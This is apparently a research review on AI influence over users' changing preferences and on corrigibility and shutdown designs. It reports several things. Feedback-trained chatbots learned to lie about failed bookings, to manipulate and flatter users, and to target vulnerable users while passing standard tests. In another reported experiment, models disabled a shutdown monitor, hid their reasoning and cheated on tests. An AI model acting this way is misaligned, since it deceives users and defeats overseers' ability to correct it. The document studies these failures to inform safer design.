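In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on conversations with simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, but its effect on the users' preferences differed in each of the four settings.

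In two settings, chatbots learned to reinforce what users already wanted or believed. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. In the other, users revealed their political opinions and the chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

A third group asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. This resembles Bob's case because the reward for influencing the person comes from their later approval, but the researchers call the setup unrealistic.

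In the last setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that didn't work. It often learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The chatbot could not book a ticket, but it could still earn a good rating if the user stopped wanting one.

Even when only 2 per cent of the therapy users would reward harmful support, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and gave them that support, while behaving properly with everyone else. After this training, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from before.

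Each conversation lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Their results show that influence can arise over a short horizon, but they don't settle the theory's prediction that a longer horizon makes it worse.

### How people change over days and weeks

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 944 people were randomly assigned to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. This is a large difference, but it may not last, because people reported their preferences straight after the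 conversation.

The same paper reports a longer trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

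| Topics | Would choose an AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups differed at the start, but the shift towards AI was still significantly larger in the first two groups after the researchers adjusted for this. Daily chatbot use was evidently not enough to change people's preferences unless the conversations could turn personal. The participants' preferences shifted towards something the system could easily provide, although nobody had trained it to shift them.

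Some of this shift may come from people learning about AI rather than from a change in what they want. In the five-minute experiments, people found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected. Someone who always wanted support and has found a new source of it will soon settle into a stable habit, which an assistant can learn. The trial also relied on what people said they would choose. It ended on day 28, so it cannot show whether the shift would last after the daily conversations stopped.

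Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether a chatbot's style makes a difference. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with one of three chatbots or used no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed users' views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the third challenged users' views.

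People in the sycophantic group became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group, an effect of 0.19 standard deviations that appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. They were no more certain of their views, so there is no sign that three weeks of agreement from the chatbot kept their opinions from changing.

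The chatbots got these styles from written instructions, so the trial does not show that training would produce sycophancy. But when another 500 people tried all three without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer who trained a chatbot on such choices would reward the style that narrowed the gap between AI and close friends.

An effect of 0.19 standard deviations is small, but an agent that profited from it could gain a good deal. In the earlier mean-reverting example, raising a person's average liking for an action by that much would add about 0.10 per round, whereas removing all the agent's uncertainty would add only 0.029. (This comparison is not in the paper and is rough, because the trial measured the effect against differences between people, not against one person's changes over time.)

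### Whether personalisation adds to the effect

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot has more influence when it knows its user. In the study, 992 people received relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long survey.

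People felt closer to the chatbot after each session, but personalisation did not speed this up. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Their comfort with asking other people had declined, except that the survey group remained as comfortable with friends and experts as before. Both personalised groups were less inclined than the group without personalisation to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is generally acceptable. So preferences shifted mainly with repeated use, and personalisation had mixed effects. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it is hard to separate the effect of using one from that of taking part in the study.

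*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. As Akbulut and colleagues summarize the results, this behaviour had some effect on attachment. Access to past chats led people to see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool, but did not make it more appealing or change their social and emotional health.

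Memory may matter more for what the assistant learns. In the five-day trial, the number of personal details people revealed rose by about 0.16 per session with the chatbot that lacked memory and 0.25 with the one that had it. If this exploratory finding holds up, an assistant with memory receives more evidence about θ, and its uncertainty falls sooner.

Personalisation might also narrow what people ask for, which would keep their preferences from changing. The trial could not detect this because the researchers chose each day's topic.

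### Changes that outlast the conversation

There is less evidence about changes that persist after people stop talking to a chatbot. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a small experiment from 2026, followed up 47 of its 53 participants after 14 to 16 days and found that the effects had not worn off. The participants were young, averaging about 23 years old, and nobody knows whether the changes would last for months. The change in their moral values is not evidence that they had become easier to satisfy.

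*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average. The reduction lasted at least two months. The experiment measured beliefs rather than preferences, but the DR-MDP includes both in θ. It also shows that lasting influence can be the reverse of what happened to Bob.

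### A population whose norms keep changing

Tomašev and colleagues simulated what personal assistants might do to a whole society. By default, their simulation has 1,000 people, each with an assistant, and runs for 10,000 steps. Each person has values V, and the assistant has a model M of those values. E stands for the values that would suit the person best under current social conditions, which change over time. In each step,

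M changes by λ(V − M), and

V changes by α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + random exploration.

In these equations, λ is how fast the assistant updates its model, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. The parameter α measures how strongly the assistant draws people back towards their recorded past values, though the paper calls it "alignment strength".

If conditions drift at a constant velocity v, a person without neighbours ends up behind them by

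(α + λ)v/(λw).

With the default values λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, a person whose assistant has no influence is 20 steps behind. The default α of 0.1 doubles the lag to 40 steps, and α = 0.5 raises it to 120. These figures follow from the paper's formula. The assistant's model is v/λ behind the person, or 10 steps, whatever α is. An assistant that measured the error in its model of the user would therefore get the same result whether it was holding the user back a little or a lot.

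The researchers also varied the speed of learning, the strength of social ties and the size of sudden shocks to E. People took longer to recover from a shock as α increased, and longest when a strong pull was combined with a slow-learning assistant. After an extreme shock, people with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α = 0.5 remained stuck with outdated values. People in the second group also kept using their assistants, because they and their assistants still agreed. Strong social ties caused a separate problem by pulling groups with different needs towards a common average, even without the assistants' influence.

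In another version, institutions respond to what people value, so E partly follows V. If institutions respond as fast as people learn, E drifts at half its outside speed when the assistants have no influence, and at a third of its outside speed with the default settings. The assistants then slow the drift itself, even though they have no incentive to. In the Gaussian model, slower drift lowers the uncertainty floor.

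Preferences in this simulation are held in place only because the researchers wrote a pull towards past values into the equations. The assistants do not optimise anything. The conclusion that the pull is harmful also assumes that adapting to E is good for people. If social conditions worsened, an assistant that slowed adaptation might protect people, and the researchers acknowledge that resisting society can sometimes be morally necessary.

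### Deference to shutdown

None of these studies measured whether a system would accept shutdown while its users' preferences drifted. Williams and colleagues came closest when they confronted a trained chatbot about treating susceptible users differently. It tended to either end the conversation or admit that it tailored its answers. These observations were informal, and the chatbot had no off switch.

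Tomašev and colleagues point out that people can control an AI only if they notice when they should override it and are able to do so. In an extension of their model, a sycophantic assistant hides how outdated its picture of the user has become, so people keep using it when they would otherwise have stopped. People might therefore rarely order such an assistant to shut down, even if it would always obey.

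An experiment on deference would therefore have to record what people wanted before the agent first acted, and compare these users with similar people who never used the agent. An experiment that recorded only how often the agent obeyed would pass Bob's system from the second round onwards.

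## Designs meant to keep deference without the incentive to influence

A design that handles changing preferences must give the agent a reason to defer even after years of learning about a person, without rewarding it for influencing what that person wants. Most proposals meet one of these requirements better than the other.

### Changing whose preferences count

One remedy is to give the agent a different objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight, including the real-time reward and the initial reward, which can lead an agent to change people or lock in their preferences. The table shows the other six. Its answers about deference are inferences from the paper's definitions, because the paper doesn't model an off switch.

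| Objective | Rule | Does the agent still defer after long learning? | Does it gain by steering? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Judge everything by the person's last preferences | No, if it can win her approval later | Yes, even over one round | It can justify any influence that ends in approval |
| Natural shifts | Judge each moment by the preferences she would have had without the agent | Only while her real preferences match those | Sometimes | It gives up on improving the natural course |
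| Constrained real-time | Maximize the real-time reward without altering the natural course | To the same extent as under exogenous drift | No, the constraint forbids it | It often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic | Maximize only the present round's reward | Yes, while it is uncertain | Not for later benefit | It is less capable and can still influence people |
| Privileged | Judge everything by one chosen set of preferences | Not once it has learned them | Sometimes | Someone has to choose the set |
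| ParetoUD | Do at least as well as inaction by every reachable set of preferences | It seldom acts at all | Only if every set approves | It may permit only inaction |

Final reward scores the whole interaction by the person's preferences at the end, on the assumption that people judge best in hindsight. If Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he values ten rounds of conspiracy theories at 1,000. If he was left alone, he values ten rounds of nothing at 100. Bob refuses if the system asks first, so Δ is 100 − 1,000 = −900, which is worse than the −700 under the real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training language models on human feedback. People rate finished answers, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

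The natural shifts design avoids this by ignoring any preferences the agent has produced. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would recover after one round without the agent. The best policy is to show him a conspiracy theory in the first round, when he would have wanted it anyway, and then stop. He still wants more in the second round, but the agent refuses because he would have recovered by then without it. The agent is serving the preferences of a hypothetical Bob, and the real Bob's answers become less informative about those preferences as the two diverge. The agent could remain uncertain about them forever and still have no reason to ask him. The design doesn't protect Derek, the would-be poet, either. He would have gone on wanting to write without encouragement, so the agent encourages him into a life he hates.

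The constrained version forbids any departure from the natural course. Since θ includes beliefs and moods, a strict reading would rule out most conversation, perhaps even asking a question. The constraint also doesn't solve the problem of permanent shutdown. In the earlier example, the person dislikes the agent today but will later want it back. Her preferences change without the agent's influence, so the agent can satisfy the constraint and still gain 36 by refusing to shut down.

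A myopic agent has no reason to influence people's preferences, because it doesn't count later rounds. It leaves the natural Bob alone and accepts a shutdown order from anyone who dislikes having it on now. It is therefore the closest of the six to the robot in the one-round off-switch game, and under exogenous drift it keeps any incentive to defer that the uncertainty floor provides. But myopia rules out useful plans as well as manipulative ones, and it doesn't prevent clickbait. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

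The privileged objective is only as good as the preferences someone chooses for it. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. If those preferences are fixed, an agent can eventually learn them, and the objection of fully updated deference applies in full.

### Why ParetoUD may permit only inaction

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, tries to allow good influence without anyone having to define it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

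EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that no other passing policy beats by some standard without doing worse by another.

The agent therefore may not do anything that would leave the person worse off than having no agent, by the standards of any state of mind the person could reach. By the natural Bob's standards, ten rounds of inaction are worth 100, and each conspiracy theory shown lowers the total by 110. Even one would leave him worse off than if the system didn't exist, so the system may show none, however much the other Bob would like them. Diana has the same payoffs, so the personal trainer may never nudge her off the couch. The rule also covers states of mind that only the agent could bring about. If the agent could talk someone into hating all help, that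 possibility could rule out help she would welcome in every other state of mind she might reach.

The agent can act only if the disagreement is limited. Suppose the system could also play Bob music, worth 12 to the natural Bob and −90 to the conspiracy theorist. Both prefer this to nothing, which is worth 10 and −100, so ParetoUD allows it. However, the rule compares expected totals, not individual acts. Ten rounds of music leave the natural Bob 20 better off than inaction, and replacing one song with a conspiracy theory would take away 112. If the system may act at random, it could give itself an 18 per cent chance of doing this once and still pass the test. (The music is an addition to the published example.)

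An agent following this rule would rarely need an off switch. If drift is normally distributed, θ can reach any value, so some reachable preference always favours having the agent off, and the agent would never start. But if every preference on its list of reachable preferences favoured the action, the agent would have no special reason to obey someone who objected because the list was wrong.

Kanwal and Tran complain that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial, since inaction always satisfies it. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is very conservative, and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, perhaps nobody should build the system.

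### Ranking obedience above the task

Other designs leave the choice of preferences open and make deference independent of them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, divides the agent's objective into five utilities, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
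3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. The task itself, with a utility between −B and B.

The agent maximizes the weighted sum, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and B is 1. An agent that acts without waiting loses 20 on deference. It could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, or 19 in all, so it waits. (These weights are only an illustration. Waiting already earns full marks for switch access.)

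Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, and only then pursues the task. This holds whatever the human and the agent each know, and even if the human makes mistakes. If the agent has learned its utilities imperfectly or plans imperfectly, its probability of failure is at most proportional to the size of those errors. The paper extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

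The reward for waiting doesn't depend on θ, so neither long learning nor drift removes it. Drift can break the bound B, however. If the task could be worth 2 in either direction, the agent in the example could gain 21 by not waiting, which is more than the 20 it would lose. Under a random walk, preferences eventually exceed any fixed bound, so the designers would have to cap the task utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* avoids the problem by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no finite amount of task value can outweigh it.

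Obedience alone does not guarantee that people benefit, so Nayebi also assumes that a vigilant human switches the agent off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average. Her vigilance is hard to maintain when the agent can influence her. Waiting would protect the natural Bob, who refuses every conspiracy theory, but not someone who approves a long series of harmless-looking suggestions and gradually comes to approve of worse ones. The truthfulness utility forbids lies, but an agent can change what people want by choosing which truths to tell. The caution utility would discourage this only if the designers had included a goal that such influence disturbs.

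### Removing the reward for avoiding correction

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, takes almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts changes. It first gives the agent a free way to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown order. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward = value of the action under the original goal if updates are refused + δ if the agent accepts them.

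The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action and looks no further ahead, because the value in the formula already accounts for the future.

Suppose an agent's goal is to reach a target, but it must cross a tile that may trigger an order to shut down. Going straight to the target is worth, say, 10 if the agent refuses to shut down, and first making a detour to a button that disables the tile is worth 9. An ordinary agent goes straight to the target and ignores the order, or makes the detour if it cannot refuse. After the transformation, accepting shutdown is worth 10 + δ on the direct route and 9 + δ on the detour, so the agent takes the direct route and shuts down if told to. A large reward for shutting down would not work as well, because the agent would then try to get itself shut down.

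Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates and doesn't reduce performance until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own preservation and that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

An experiment tested the idea on three language models using only prompts. The models had to pass coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. This fell to 1 per cent when the prompt described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17 per cent to almost none, but the models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time.

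That last figure matters for influenceable drift because the transformation makes the agent accept correction but leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. If the original goal is Bob's real-time reward over ten rounds, showing him a conspiracy theory in the first round is worth 800, and waiting a round is worth 710. Applying Hudson's rule to Bob's case adds δ to both values, which leaves their order unchanged, so the system still shows him the conspiracy theory. Bob could stop it, even mid-action, but he may still want to for only one round. The transformed agent has no incentive to influence people to avoid correction, but it keeps any incentive it had to influence them in pursuit of its goal.

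The design works better when preferences drift for reasons unrelated to the agent. Hudson lists a change in what people want as one of three main reasons for updating an agent's goal, and the agent doesn't become less willing to accept updates as it learns. But it will keep pursuing what people used to want until someone notices that its goal is out of date and sends an update.

### Having no preference about when to stop

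The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes to remove the agent's interest in how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the theorem behind his idea. Under six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and makes choices, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press. Thornley therefore gives his agent incomplete preferences, so that it can prefer one course of events to another only if it runs equally long in both.

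Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained agents to behave in this way and reported the results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The researchers scored each agent on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (coins expected in a game of length l ÷ the most an agent could expect in that length).

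Neutrality is highest when every possible length l is equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutrality reduces performance. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets 100. A perfectly neutral agent chooses at random and gets 50.5 on average, yet it also has a perfect Usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with other agents in games of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Hudson adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as certain, and so may not be fully corrigible.

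The proposal works well when a person orders a permanent shutdown and will later change her mind. The agents with the real-time and initial rewards resisted in different cases because they compared a long future with a short one. An agent that cannot make this comparison has no reason to resist in either case, regardless of how her preferences drift or how well it can predict them. If paused rounds count towards the length of the future, however, pausing and continuing to operate last equally long, and the agent may again prefer one to the other.

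Nor does the proposal remove the motive for steering. Ten rounds of conspiracy theories and ten rounds of nothing last equally long, so an agent with Bob's real-time reward still prefers the first, by 800 to 100. (These applications to drift are inferences. The published experiments had no people in them.)

### Governing how preferences change

None of these three designs says how much an agent may change a person. Kanwal and Tran make this the main question in *Constructive Alignment*. They regard influence as unavoidable and often good, so they want to govern it instead of eliminating it. In their model, a person's preferences have several layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. The system maximizes its estimate of her well-being within five constraints:

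- It may not create too much conflict between the layers.
- She must be able to endorse the outcome afterwards.
- Her preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- It may not increase the factual errors that shape what she wants.
- The less certain it is about her preferences, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

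Bob's case shows why the plan needs several constraints. The second constraint doesn't protect him, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he endorses what happened to him. The fourth protects him if the theories are false, and the third protects him if the limits are tight enough.

The third constraint has a gap, however. It measures the distance between the *expected* preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline:

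Σ d(E[θ_t | policy], E[θ_t | baseline]) ≤ B,

where B is now a budget for influence. If θ follows a random walk, its expected value at every later time is its value today. An agent that freezes θ today produces exactly the same expected value, so the measured influence is zero. The agent in the earlier temperature example had a strong reason to do this, and the constraint would not stop it. (The paper does not discuss this case.) Comparing the whole distribution of θ, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence, would close the gap. The fifth constraint might also forbid the freeze, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it.

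Deference is weaker here than in the ranked design. Only the fifth constraint resembles deference, and it relaxes as the system becomes more confident about what the person wants.

A more basic objection is that someone has to decide which changes are legitimate. The framework doesn't specify the size of the budget, the measure of distance, or the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also concede that preserving the natural course would be wrong if it leads through addiction or violence. Whoever sets these terms decides what a good change is, just as the designer of a privileged objective does. They reply that every system that influences people already embodies such a decision, and that making it explicit lets people examine and dispute it. This is a fair defence of writing the constraints down, but it doesn't settle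 who should write them, and a company that profits from people's attachment to its chatbot would be a poor choice.

### Uncertainty as one safeguard among several

Rules that make an agent obey do not help it recognize when it is about to make a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* therefore combines strict priority for shutdown with uncertainty about the person's utility, which a robot needs in order to keep consulting people who sometimes make mistakes. It also recommends letting people say that they cannot compare two options. If the robot forces a person to choose between such options, she may choose differently each time and appear unreliable, which gives the robot less reason to consult her. An agent that allows for preference change might instead wrongly conclude that she keeps changing her mind.

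Uncertainty also helps an agent use people's attention well. Nayebi's agent waits for a decision every time, but if each question takes up people's time, they are better off answering only the close ones. A workable compromise would be for the agent to obey every order to stop, whatever it believes, and use its uncertainty to decide which questions to ask unprompted.

Relying on uncertainty alone is much riskier. How strongly the agent defers then depends on its beliefs about how fast preferences drift, how often people err and what they could possibly want, and the designers may be unable to check any of these beliefs. They can at least test a rule about obeying orders by giving orders, although a test cannot cover every situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that for an agent that cares about human preferences, stronger safeguards may not be worth the loss of performance. But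 this assumes that training has made the agent care, and an off switch is mainly for cases in which it has not.

Even the compromise of letting the agent skip some questions brings back one motive for influence. An agent that must always ask someone who never errs gains nothing by making her more predictable, but an agent that may skip questions can benefit from doing so. In the earlier mean-reverting example, where each question lowers the payoff by 0.05, an agent that asks selectively would gain another 0.019 per round if it had no uncertainty left to resolve. It could eventually get nearly all of that gain by stopping her preferences from drifting.
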